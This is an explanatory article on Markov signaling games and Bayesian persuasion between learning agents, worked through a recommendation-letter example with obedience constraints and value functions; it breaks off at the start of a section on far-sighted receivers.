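# Markov signaling games: strategic communication between learning agents whose interests partly conflict

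## One-shot persuasion, cheap talk and the recommendation letter

A Markov signaling game is a model of communication between two agents that learn by trial and error and whose interests partly conflict. The sender observes the state of the world and sends signals but takes no other action. The receiver observes less, and its actions determine both agents' rewards and influence the next state. The sender can therefore increase its own reward only by sending signals that the receiver has reason to follow. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model to bring a problem from economics into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior from the rewards that follow its actions.

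How far can someone who knows more steer a rational listener who is aware that the speaker has an agenda? The question is interesting mainly in mixed-motive situations, where the two parties' interests partly conflict. Economists have studied it under two rival assumptions. In Bayesian persuasion the speaker can make a binding promise about how the signals will depend on the facts, and in cheap talk the speaker cannot. The choice of assumption changes the results a great deal, and it matters for learning agents because nothing in ordinary training makes a sender keep a promise.

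### Persuasion with a binding promise

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard one-shot model. There is a state s that the receiver cannot see. Both parties start from the same prior belief μ₀(s), the probability of each state before any signal arrives. The sender chooses a signaling scheme φ(σ | s), a rule that gives the probability of each signal σ in each state. The sender also has commitment: it fixes the scheme, tells the receiver what the scheme is, and keeps to it. Nature then draws the state, the scheme produces a signal, and the receiver works out a posterior belief, the probability of each state in light of the signal, by Bayes' rule:

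μ(s | σ) = μ₀(s) · φ(σ | s) / P(σ), where P(σ) = Σₛ μ₀(s) · φ(σ | s)

The receiver takes whichever action has the highest expected reward under that posterior. Both parties' rewards depend on the state and the action, not on the signal. A signal therefore gets its meaning only from how the scheme uses it, as Dughmi and Xu (2015) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants correct verdicts, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the result in full. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to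 produce convictions.

### The recommendation letter game

Dughmi's survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* recast the courtroom example as a job market, and Lin and colleagues used that version as their simplest test case. A professor (the sender) writes to a recruiter (the receiver) about a student. One student in three is strong and the rest are weak. Both parties know these odds, but only the professor knows whether this student is strong. The recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for each hire, strong or weak, so both want strong students hired, but only the professor wants weak ones hired.

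Suppose the professor writes nothing, or writes the same letter for everybody. Hiring a student would then earn the recruiter 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · (−1) = −1/3 on average. This is less than the 0 from not hiring, so the recruiter hires nobody and both get 0.

If the professor reports every student's quality honestly, the recruiter hires exactly the strong third. Each of them earns 1/3 per student on average.

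The professor can do better than that by lying some of the time. Let the professor recommend every strong student and also a fraction q of the weak ones. A letter of recommendation then arrives with probability 1/3 + 2q/3, and by Bayes' rule the chance that a recommended student is strong is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2q/3) = 1 / (1 + 2q)

Hiring on a recommendation earns the recruiter that probability minus its complement, or (1 − 2q) / (1 + 2q). This is positive when q is below one half, so the recruiter will keep following the letters as the professor raises q almost to one half. Each increase brings the professor more hires. Lin and colleagues write q as 1/2 − ε, with ε small and positive, which gives the professor 2/3 − 2ε/3 and the recruiter 2ε/3. If q = 0.45 and there are 300 students, the professor recommends all 100 strong students and 90 of the 200 weak ones. The recruiter hires all 190, for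 a net payoff of 10.

| The professor's scheme | The recruiter's response | Professor | Recruiter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information | Hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Honest report | Hires the strong students | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all strong students and just under half of the weak ones | Hires everyone recommended | nearly 2/3 | nearly 0 |

If q is even slightly above one half, a recommended student is more likely weak than strong, so the recruiter stops hiring and the professor's payoff falls from about 2/3 to 0. At exactly one half, the recruiter is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, which makes the payoffs exactly 2/3 for the professor and 0 for the recruiter. A learning receiver may not do so, which is why q is kept just under one half.

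No other scheme gives the professor more than 2/3. The recruiter's posterior beliefs must average out to the prior of 1/3, so letters that raise the recruiter's belief must be balanced by letters that lower it. The recruiter hires only when the posterior chance of a strong student is at least 1/2. If that happened for more than two thirds of students, the average posterior would exceed 1/3, which is impossible. The professor's best scheme reaches this limit, since the posterior is 1/2 after a recommendation and 0 without one, and 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 0 = 1/3.

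Hiring a strong student gives the professor and recruiter a combined payoff of 2, and hiring a weak one gives 1 − 1 = 0. The total is therefore 2/3 under both honesty and the professor's best scheme, and the lies only move the recruiter's share to the professor. As a measure of play in this game, the sum of rewards does not distinguish an honest professor from one who exploits the recruiter almost to the limit.

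Kamenica and Gentzkow show that whether partial honesty is the sender's best choice depends on the shape of the sender's expected payoff, plotted against the receiver's belief. The sender should reveal everything if the curve is convex (bending upward) and nothing if it is concave (bending downward). Dughmi notes that the curve is convex when the two parties' rewards are always equal, and concave when they always sum to zero. In the letter game the curve is a step, at 0 until the belief reaches one half and at 1 from there on. A step is neither convex nor concave, which is why the sender gains by mixing truth and lies.

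### The linear program and its obedience constraints

Finding the best scheme looks like a hard search, since the sender could use any number of signals with any probabilities. It reduces to a linear program (the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints) once each signal is a recommended action. Write rⁱ(s, a) for the sender's reward and rʲ(s, a) for the receiver's when the receiver takes action a in state s, and φ(a | s) for the probability of recommending a in state s. The sender's problem is then to

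maximize Σₛ μ₀(s) Σₐ φ(a | s) · rⁱ(s, a)

subject to Σₛ μ₀(s) · φ(a | s) · [rʲ(s, a) − rʲ(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and a′,

with the further conditions that the probabilities φ(a | s) are not negative and sum to 1 in each state. The inequalities in the middle are the obedience constraints. They ensure that the receiver does at least as well by following each recommendation as by taking any other action.

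Bayes' rule shows why they have that effect. Take any recommendation a that the scheme sometimes makes, and divide its constraint by P(a), the total probability of that recommendation. Because P(a) is positive, the direction of the inequality does not change. But μ₀(s) · φ(a | s) / P(a) is exactly the posterior μ(s | a), so the constraint becomes

Σₛ μ(s | a) · rʲ(s, a) ≥ Σₛ μ(s | a) · rʲ(s, a′)

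The left side is the receiver's expected reward from obeying, given what the recommendation reveals about the state. The right side is its expected reward from doing a′ instead. A rational receiver has no reason to disobey, even if it knows that the sender chose the scheme for selfish reasons.

In the letter game, the program has two unknowns, the probability x of recommending a strong student and the probability y of recommending a weak one. The professor maximizes x/3 + 2y/3. The obedience constraint for "hire" is x/3 − 2y/3 ≥ 0, or y ≤ x/2. The constraint for "do not hire" simplifies to y ≤ (1 + x)/2, which holds whenever y ≤ x/2. The solution is x = 1 and y = 1/2, which gives the professor an expected payoff of 2/3, as before.

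Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender loses nothing by being restricted to recommendations. Their argument closely resembles the revelation principle, a standard result on the design of auctions and other institutions, and the literature on persuasion often uses the same name for it. For example, the professor might have three kinds of letter, "outstanding", "promising" and "adequate", and the recruiter might hire on either of the top two. The professor can replace those two with a single letter that reads "hire". Hiring was the recruiter's best response to each of them, so it is still the best response when the recruiter knows only that the letter would have been one or the other. The same students get jobs, and both parties' payoffs stay the same. Merging signals in this way for each action leaves at most one signal per action. The argument relies on a receiver that always picks its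 best action exactly. Lin and colleagues doubt that the restriction suits receivers that are still learning, and their extended obedience constraints allow signals that need not name an action.

The program is easy to solve here because there are only two states and two actions. Dughmi and Xu studied receivers who choose among many options of uncertain quality, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of options. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the options' payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. When the payoffs are independent but follow different distributions, even calculating the sender's best achievable payoff is #P-hard, which roughly means that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

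All of this assumes that the professor can commit to a scheme. Yet whenever the scheme leaves a weak student without a recommendation, a professor who has promised q = 0.45 would gain by writing one anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases in which an outside constraint removes this temptation: a law that obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence, a school's fixed grading policy, or a public registry in which researchers must enter the design of a drug trial before enrolling anyone. Dughmi adds that the operator of an automated scheme could publish its source code for receivers to audit, and that a sender who plays for a long time may keep its word to protect its reputation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender with commitment does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same rewards, so the professor can expect at most 2/3 even without commitment.

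### Talk without commitment

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as costless, non-binding and unverifiable communication. The sender sees the state and then sends whatever message suits it at that moment, without any prior commitment. The theory looks for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, the state is a point on a line, and the sender would like a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. The further apart the two parties' preferred actions are, the fewer intervals an equilibrium can have.

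*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two examples that show the extremes. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer must give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard, she can tell the employer the truth, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, so the claim carries no information. The professor is in much the same position as Sally in the second example, and without commitment the letters lose their value. The theorems on senders who cannot commit make this precise.

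Honest talk may fail to get started even where it would help both sides. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT that every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If the recruiter ignores letters, the professor has no reason to prefer one letter to another and may as well write them at random, and the recruiter is right to ignore random letters. Commitment removes the problem because the scheme the sender has announced establishes what each signal means.

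Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd as a prediction about people with aligned interests, because people share a language and start from its usual meanings. This argument is reasonable for Sally and her employer, but it applies much less to two programs that start with arbitrary signals, such as 0 and 1, and have to develop any meaning themselves.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Persuasion and cheap talk, as described so far, are single encounters. Reinforcement learning usually concerns a long series of decisions, and its basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The letter game fits this model trivially, because hiring one student does not affect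 the quality of the next.

An agent's policy π gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Often the agent receives only an observation o that leaves out part of the state, which makes its problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The receiver in Lin and colleagues' model faces such a problem. At each step it chooses an action a using its own observation and the sender's signal σ, so its policy is π(a | o, σ).

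Because rewards arrive over time, the agent needs a way to compare early ones with late ones. The usual method is to multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The agent tries to maximize the expected return, where the return is the next reward, plus γ times the one after it, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes two steps late is multiplied by 0.81. A myopic receiver considers only the present reward, as if γ were 0. A far-sighted receiver also considers later rewards, but there are none in one-shot persuasion.

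Policy gradient methods are a common way to learn a policy. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, which in practice are usually the weights of a neural network. The agent acts, records what followed, and shifts the parameters so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable and actions which turned out worse become less so. In Lin and colleagues' notation the receiver's parameters move along the average of

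A(o, σ, a) · ∇θ log π(a | o, σ)

Here ∇θ log π(a | o, σ) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the action just taken. The advantage A is the expected return from that action minus the expected return in that situation overall.

Suppose the recruiter's policy is a single number p, the probability of hiring a recommended student. The average reward per recommendation is p · (1 − 2q) / (1 + 2q). When q = 0.45, the fraction is about 0.05, so learning pushes p up. When q = 0.6, it is about −0.09, so learning pushes p down. The recruiter therefore arrives at the response that follows from Bayes' rule without knowing q, the prior or the rule itself. Learning may be slow, though. At q = 0.45 each hire brings either 1 or −1, and the recruiter would have to hire about 1,400 recommended students before an average gain of 0.05 was two standard errors above zero. The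 evidence that the letters are worth following gets weaker as the professor approaches the most profitable scheme.

The calculation also treats q as fixed. If the professor is learning too, q changes while the recruiter is still gathering evidence about it, and a value of p that suited last month's letters may be wrong for this month's. Lin and colleagues call this non-stationarity, and it arises whenever several agents learn in the same environment.

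## What a Markov signaling game is and how it differs from one-shot persuasion

In the letter game, hiring one student has no effect on the next. A Markov signaling game allows such effects. The receiver's action today helps to determine the state that both agents face tomorrow, so a signal can bring the sender gains or losses many steps later. Lin and colleagues define the game as a tuple, a list of the items that one must specify to describe it:

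G = (i, j, S, O, Σ, A, Rⁱ, Rʲ, p, q)

The letter game is almost too simple to show what all of these are for. Lin and colleagues explain their harder test case, Reaching Goals, with a story about two selfish pirates on one ship who want to sail to different islands. The navigator sees the whole map but cannot steer, and the helmsman can steer but knows only where the ship is.

| Symbol | Meaning | Letter game | Pirate ship |
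| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i, j | Sender and receiver | Professor, recruiter | Navigator, helmsman |
| S | Possible states | Strong student, weak student | Positions of the ship and both islands |
| O | Possible observations of the receiver | None | Positions of the ship |
| q | Rule that produces the observation from the state | None | Picks out the ship's position |
| Σ | Possible signals | Two letters, 0 and 1 | Marks on a grid the size of the map |
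| A | Possible actions of the receiver | Hire, do not hire | Up, down, left, right |
| Rⁱ | Sender's reward | 1 for any hire | Positive at the navigator's island |
| Rʲ | Receiver's reward | 1 for a strong hire, −1 for a weak one | Positive at the helmsman's island |
| p | Probabilities of the next state | A new student, strong one time in three | The ship moves, and an island it reaches reappears elsewhere |

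(Σ on its own is the set of signals. With a subscript it still means a sum.) Each step of the game then runs as follows:

1. The sender sees the state sₜ.
2. The environment produces the receiver's observation oₜ from sₜ. Both agents see it.
3. The sender draws a signal σₜ with probability φ(σₜ | sₜ, oₜ).
4. The receiver, which sees only oₜ and σₜ, draws an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | oₜ, σₜ).
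5. The sender gets Rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ), the receiver gets Rʲ(sₜ, aₜ), and the environment draws the next state with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The tuple does not include the signaling scheme φ and the policy π because the agents learn them. It also omits the discount factor and the probabilities of the first state, although both are needed to compute a return. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) restates much the same model and gives each agent its own discount factor.

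Lin and colleagues also require that the information hidden from the receiver affect the receiver's payoff. A professor who knew only a student's favorite color would have an informational advantage over the recruiter but could not use it to influence the recruiter's decision.

### Four value functions and why the signal drops out

A value function gives the expected return from some starting point, assuming that both agents keep to their current φ and π from then on. Lin and colleagues define four of them for the sender, which differ in how much of the present step has already happened:

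- Vⁱ(s) is the expected return when the state is s and the sender has not yet sent a signal.
- Qⁱ(s, σ) is the expected return once the sender has sent σ in state s.
- Uⁱ(s, σ, a) is the expected return once the receiver has also responded with action a.
- Wⁱ(s, a) is the expected return when the receiver takes a in state s, with no mention of the signal.

The receiver has the same four functions, with its own rewards in place of the sender's. Two Bellman equations, which express a value now in terms of values one step later, connect the sender's functions. Lin and colleagues derive them from the order of events:

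Vⁱ(s) = Σₒ q(o | s) Σ_σ φ(σ | s, o) Σₐ π(a | o, σ) · Uⁱ(s, σ, a)

Uⁱ(s, σ, a) = Rⁱ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · Vⁱ(s′)

The upper equation averages over the observation, then the signal, then the action within a step. The lower one adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state.

In the lower equation, σ appears on the left but not on the right, because once the state and action are fixed, the signal affects neither the reward nor the next state. So Uⁱ(s, σ, a) equals Wⁱ(s, a) for every σ. For example, if the recruiter hires a weak student, the professor gains the same amount whether the letter was glowing or lukewarm.

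This simplification also depends on the agents having no memory. Lin and colleagues specify that the receiver's policy uses only the current message. If the recruiter kept old letters and compared them with how the hires turned out, a dishonest letter could reduce the recruiter's trust the next year. The letter would then harm the professor beyond the hire itself, and U would no longer reduce to W.

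W doesn't depend on the signal sent at this step, but it does depend on the signaling scheme, because it includes the value of later states, which depends on what the sender will signal in those states. If the professor starts lying more often, W changes even for today's student.

The signal does matter to Q, but only through the receiver. When the state fixes the observation, as on the pirate ship,

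Qⁱ(s, σ) = Σₐ π(a | o, σ) · Wⁱ(s, a)

If the receiver ignores signals, π(a | o, σ) is the same for every σ, and so is Q. The sender then has no reason to prefer one signal to another and can't learn from its experience to signal better. This is babbling, written in terms of value functions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes more generally that a learning speaker using a free communication channel gets feedback only through the listener's behavior.

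Wʲ(s, a) is the receiver's expected return from action a in state s. Because the receiver does not see s, it has to average Wʲ(s, a) over the states that remain possible after its observation and the signal. This average depends on the sender's scheme, which the receiver does not see either.

### The features that set the game apart

Lin and colleagues list four distinctive features of their model, starting with unequal information. The sender sees the full state, and the receiver's observation is common knowledge, so the sender knows exactly what the receiver is missing and the receiver has no private information.

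The two agents' interests may also differ, unlike in the signaling games of the philosopher David Lewis, where both parties want the same action in every state and only have to develop a shared code. Lin and colleagues assume that each agent maximizes its own reward, but they put no limit on what that reward may be. A sender could adopt Rⁱ + Rʲ as its reward and would then pursue the good of both agents by maximizing it. Even such a sender need not be honest. In the letter game, a professor with this reward would get 2 for a strong hire and 0 for a weak one, and would be indifferent between honesty and recommending some weak students as long as the recruiter kept following the letters.

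Signals in a Markov signaling game also have no direct effect on anyone's reward. A professor can praise a weak student as freely as a strong one, and Lin and colleagues accordingly classify the communication as cheap talk. The name can mislead because economists often use "signaling game" for the opposite case. In that case, as Garrido-Merchán describes it, sending a message reduces the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on the sender's type, and the message is credible because a weak type would lose too much by imitating a strong one.

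Finally, the receiver's actions determine both agents' payoffs, although the receiver lacks the information to choose them well. The receiver can always ignore the signals and act on its own observation, and the return it can get that way limits how much the sender can gain by signaling.

### Point by point against one-shot persuasion

| | One-shot Bayesian persuasion | Markov signaling game |
| --- | --- | --- |
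| Announced policy | The sender announces a scheme and keeps to it | The sender announces nothing, and the receiver learns from experience |
| Signal set | One signal for each action is enough | Any set, often the set of states |
| Receiver's horizon | The present reward | Present and later rewards, discounted by γ |
| Knowledge of payoffs | Both agents know the receiver's rewards in advance | Both agents learn about rewards during training |
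| Source of the prior | Given in advance, and the same under every scheme | The state frequencies that φ and π produce |

The missing announcement is the most important of these differences. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides commitment into fixing a scheme, announcing it and keeping to it. Between updates, a learning sender's parameters (η in the paper) fix a scheme, and its signals come from that scheme. But nobody tells the receiver what the scheme is, and the next update may change it. Lin and colleagues expect the many interactions in training to build the trust that an announcement would otherwise provide.

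According to a review by Kamenica (2019), a sender can achieve the outcomes of full commitment without a promise if it publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides how much of that to reveal in verifiable messages. This substitute is unavailable in a Markov signaling game because the sender sees everything from the start and the receiver can verify nothing. Sreenivas and Larson instead let the sender commit in a special first state, where its only move is to choose a probability p. For the rest of the episode, with probability p the sender recommends the action that is best for the receiver, and otherwise it recommends the action that is best for itself. This makes commitment an ordinary action within a Markov model, but it also reduces the sender's choice of scheme to a single number.

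The sets of signals differ too. Lin and colleagues do not restrict the sender to recommending actions. They often use the set of states as signals, so a signal describes the world and the receiver decides what to do. Several signals may then lead to the same action. Sreenivas and Larson require only that the set of signals include the receiver's actions.

In one-shot persuasion, the sender needs the prior and the receiver's rewards to write down the obedience constraints. Lin, Zhu and colleagues note that earlier work leaves open whether the receiver also knows the sender's rewards. The receiver doesn't need them to decide whether to obey an announced scheme, but they matter if it wants to bargain. For example, a recruiter who knows that the professor profits from every hire also knows that refusing to hire would hurt the professor. In the Markov game, both agents start without knowing the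 rewards or the transition probabilities, though the version of the sender's training with obedience constraints also estimates the receiver's returns.

#### A far-sighted receiver without a memory

This kind of bargaining makes sense only if the receiver cares about the future, as it does in a Markov signaling game. Lin and colleagues point out that the recruiter might refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters satisfy the obedience constraints, to make the professor more honest later. They conclude that the optimality of the receiver's policy is "undefined in this setting".

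The formal model leaves little room for such a threat, though. A recruiter with a policy π(a | o, σ) cannot refuse to hire anyone until the letters improve, because the policy has no record of past letters. The recruiter could exert this pressure only across updates, if training kept it refusing long enough for the professor's scheme to change. Ordinary policy gradient learning does not optimize for this, because it treats the professor as part of the environment. The receiver in the experiments also gave little weight to future rewards. Lin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward two steps away counted for a hundredth of its face value. They add that discount factors up to 0.8 worked in later runs.

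The paper also does not specify an equilibrium concept. Lin and colleagues discuss equilibria informally and define the sender's problem precisely, as maximizing Vⁱ under constraints for a given receiver, but they do not say which pairs of φ and π count as solutions of the game. "The best outcome" could therefore mean either the best scheme for a sender that can commit or a pair of policies from which neither agent would gain by deviating alone. The two generally differ.

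#### A prior that depends on the scheme

In one-shot persuasion the prior μ₀ is a fact about the world. Two thirds of students are weak, whatever the professor writes. In the Markov game Lin and colleagues replace it with the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that the game spends in each state:

d(s) = h(s) / Σₓ h(x), where h(s) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(sₖ = s)

Here h(s) counts the expected visits to s and gives less weight to later ones. With d in place of the prior and the receiver's long-run value Wʲ in place of its immediate reward, the obedience constraints become

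Σₛ d(s) · φ(a | s) · [Wʲ(s, a) − Wʲ(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and a′

The formula looks like the earlier one, but d and Wʲ now depend on φ. Changing the scheme changes both what each signal reveals about the state and how often each state comes up. For instance, a navigator's past signals influence where the ship usually is. The constraints are therefore no longer linear in φ, so the sender cannot find its best scheme by solving one linear program.

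The sender's private information can also affect what happens next. Lin and colleagues contrast this with one kind of Markov persuasion process, in which that information affects only the current payoffs.

### A letter game that one weak hire can end

A small change to the letter game illustrates these differences. A new student still arrives at each step, strong with probability 1/3, and the rewards stay the same. But if the recruiter hires a weak student, the game ends for good, perhaps because the firm closes its graduate program. There are now three states, "strong", "weak" and "over", and the recruiter can see whether the game is over but not whether the student is strong.

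Suppose first that the professor has commitment. The professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, and the recruiter hires everyone recommended. At each step the professor then gets a hire with probability 1/3 + 2x/3, and the game survives with probability 1 − 2x/3. Let v be the professor's expected return just before a student arrives. It satisfies

v = 1/3 + 2x/3 + γ · (1 − 2x/3) · v

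and therefore

v = (1/3 + 2x/3) / (1 − γ + 2γx/3)

A higher x raises the numerator, because the professor gets more hires per step. It also raises the denominator, because the game is likely to end sooner.

#### What the recruiter will accept

A weak hire now costs the recruiter its future as well as a point, so one might expect it to insist on better letters than before. In fact the limit does not move. Let u be the recruiter's expected return from following the letters, which is the same fraction with 1/3 − 2x/3 on top. Compared with refusing a recommended student, hiring gains 1 if the student is strong. If the student is weak, it loses 1 and also the future, which is worth γu. Obedience requires

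1/3 − (2x/3) · (1 + γu) ≥ 0

Substituting for u turns the left side into

(1 − 2x) · (1 − γ) / [3 · (1 − γ + 2γx/3)]

Since γ is below 1, this is at least zero exactly when x is at most 1/2, as in the one-shot game. The future doesn't change this threshold because at x = 1/2 the recruiter breaks even on every letter, so it loses nothing if the game ends.

#### When honesty is the most profitable scheme

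Within that limit, the professor wants the x that makes v largest. The slope of v with respect to x has the same sign as 6 − 8γ for every x, so when γ is below 3/4, v rises with x and the professor should lie as much as the recruiter will tolerate. If γ is above 3/4, v falls with x and the professor should not lie at all. Withholding letters from strong students never helps, since it loses hires without making the game last longer.

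| Discount factor γ | Professor's return if honest (x = 0) | Professor's return at x = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

The row for γ = 0 is the one-shot game. At γ = 0.9, honesty earns the professor twice as much as x = 1/2, the best scheme in one-shot persuasion. The recruiter gains even more from honesty, because honest letters earn the recruiter as much as they earn the professor, while letters with x = 1/2 earn the recruiter nothing.

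The occupancy measure shows where the professor's losses come from. At γ = 0.9 and x = 1/2, the game spends 75 percent of its discounted time in the state "over", where nobody earns anything, whereas it never reaches that state if the letters are honest. While the game lasts, one student in three is strong under either scheme, so in this example the meaning of a letter changes only with x. In richer games, such as the pirates', the relative frequency of the states in which play continues may change too.

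#### Honesty without a promise

Now take away the commitment. Suppose that the professor has been honest, the recruiter follows the letters, and a weak student turns up. If the professor tells the truth, the recruiter does not hire, and the professor goes on to the next student. This is worth Wⁱ(weak, do not hire) = γv. With x = 0, v is 1/(3(1 − γ)), so the truth is worth γ/(3(1 − γ)). If the professor lies, the recruiter hires and the game ends, so Wⁱ(weak, hire) = 1. The lie is better only if

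γ / (3(1 − γ)) < 1, which means γ < 3/4

At γ = 0.9, telling the truth is worth 3 to the professor and lying is worth 1. At γ = 0.5, telling the truth is worth 1/3, so the professor would lie. The professor gains nothing from a single lie when γ is at least 3/4. A plan to lie repeatedly cannot do better, because the first successful lie ends the game.

The recruiter has no reason to deviate either, because every recommended student is strong and every other student is weak. Honest letters and a trusting recruiter therefore form an equilibrium, and the professor does not need to promise anything.

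Patience alone would not have this effect. In the original letter game, where a weak hire leaves the next student unaffected, a lie to a trusting recruiter is worth 1 + γv and the truth is worth γv. Lying gains 1 for every value of γ, because a recruiter without a memory will trust the next letter just as much. Honesty is self-enforcing in the modified game because a lie changes the state, so the environment imposes a penalty that the recruiter's own policy could not.

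Babbling also remains an equilibrium, as it does in every cheap talk game. Garrido-Merchán concludes that when learning agents finish training with an unused channel, they may have converged correctly to one of the game's equilibria. When γ is at least 3/4, the professor no longer needs a promise to keep from lying, but an announcement could still help the two agents reach the honest equilibrium.

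### Extensions to more capable senders and larger groups

Lin and colleagues sketch several ways to enlarge the model. The easiest is to let the sender act as well as signal, as if the navigator could also lower the sails. The sender then has an action policy that depends on the state and the signal it has just sent. The signal matters because it affects how the receiver responds, and a good action has to fit the likely response.

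Another extension gives the sender only a partial view of the state. If the sender still sees everything that the receiver sees, the problem is manageable, because the sender can estimate the rest of the state from its sequence of observations. The problem is much harder if the receiver has private information. For example, a professor may know a student's coursework, while a recruiter has interviewed the student. To predict how the recruiter will respond to a recommendation letter, the professor has to guess how the interview went. Lin and colleagues leave this case to future work.

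With several senders, one could set up a separate Markov signaling game for each, but Lin and colleagues note that this would ignore how the senders affect one another. If two professors recommend different students for one job, the effect of each letter depends on the other, and the model would need a rule for how the recruiter combines them. Zhang (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design*, studies a related setting where several agents each choose one of several signal sources and then act. The designer sends one of the signals and tries to give every agent a reason to choose it. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Zhang specifies the equilibria the design is meant to bring about.

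Lin and colleagues also describe a version with one sender and several receivers. The sender has a private channel to each receiver, and rewards and transitions depend on all the receivers' actions together. The rule for updating the sender's scheme still applies, but the extended obedience constraints are harder to apply because whether one receiver should follow its signal depends on how the others respond to theirs.

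The number of possible signals also grows quickly with the number of receivers. With four signals per channel and ten receivers, the sender chooses among 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations in every state. Drawing each receiver's signal independently avoids this growth and reduces the problem to the one-receiver case, but the sender can then no longer coordinate the signals. Suppose a sender wants to split two obedient drivers between two equally good roads. If it tosses a separate coin for each driver, both end up on the same road half the time, whereas a joint scheme can send them to different roads every time. Lin and colleagues leave subtler ways of breaking up the signaling scheme for later work and ran no experiments with more than one receiver.

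## Theorems for senders who commit to a policy in advance

Most theorems on sequential persuasion assume that the sender commits to a policy in advance, although a Markov signaling game does not. With commitment, the problem is to find the best policy to announce for the whole interaction. Its difficulty depends mainly on whether the receiver looks ahead.

### Two models with one name

Two models are called a "Markov persuasion process". In both, the sender and the receiver see a public state s, and only the sender sees additional information ω. Nature draws a new ω from a prior μ at every step. The receiver's action influences the next public state.

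Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) proposed the earlier model in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*. In it, ω affects both agents' rewards but not the next state, and a single receiver, myopic or far-sighted, acts over infinitely many steps. One of their examples is a navigation app that has congestion data for each road. Congestion changes the driver's reward for taking a road, but the driver's next position depends only on which road they take.

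The name comes from *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In its model, ω can also influence the next state, and the interaction ends after a fixed number of steps, H. A new receiver arrives at each step, acts once and leaves, so it has no reason to look ahead. The model is meant for platforms that deal with thousands of drivers, shoppers or advertisers a day.

If one weak hire can end the letter game, the game fits Wu and colleagues' model but not Gan and colleagues', because the student's quality, ω, determines whether a hire ends it.

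### Myopic receivers leave a tractable problem

A myopic receiver in state s obeys a recommendation if

Σ_ω μ(ω | s) · φ(a | s, ω) · [rʲ(s, ω, a) − rʲ(s, ω, a′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and a′

These are the one-shot obedience constraints, written once for each public state. The constraints for one state do not mention the scheme in any other state. The sender can therefore treat the schemes that satisfy them as a menu of its own actions in that state, and it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its best value satisfies

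V(s) = max_φ Σ_ω μ(ω | s) Σₐ φ(a | s, ω) · [rⁱ(s, ω, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, ω, a) · V(s′)]

where the maximum runs over schemes that the receiver would obey. The menu is infinite, but linear inequalities describe it, and Gan and colleagues use this to prove that the sender can find its best policy in polynomial time. In their simulations on random problems, the best policy earned the sender nearly as much as direct control of the receiver would have, as long as the two agents' rewards were independent or positively related.

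With a fixed number of steps, Wu and colleagues solve the same kind of equation backward from the last step, with one linear program per state and step. For example, suppose the modified letter game has ten students, a different recruiter for each, and no discounting, and that it ends early if anyone hires a weak student. Each recruiter cares about only one student, so the professor can recommend at most half of the weak ones.

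With the last student, the professor has no future payoff to lose and gets the one-shot payoff of 2/3. With the second-to-last, a successful lie gains 1 and forfeits the 2/3 still to come, so the professor should lie, and the last two students together yield 10/9. With the third-to-last, a lie still gains 1 but forfeits 10/9, so the professor should be honest, and the same holds for every earlier student. The best policy is therefore to be honest about the first eight students and then lie about the last two as much as the recruiters will tolerate. This policy gets the professor 3.78 hires on average, compared with 3.33 for always being honest and 1.97 for always lying as much as the recruiters will tolerate.

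### Far-sighted receivers make it NP-hard

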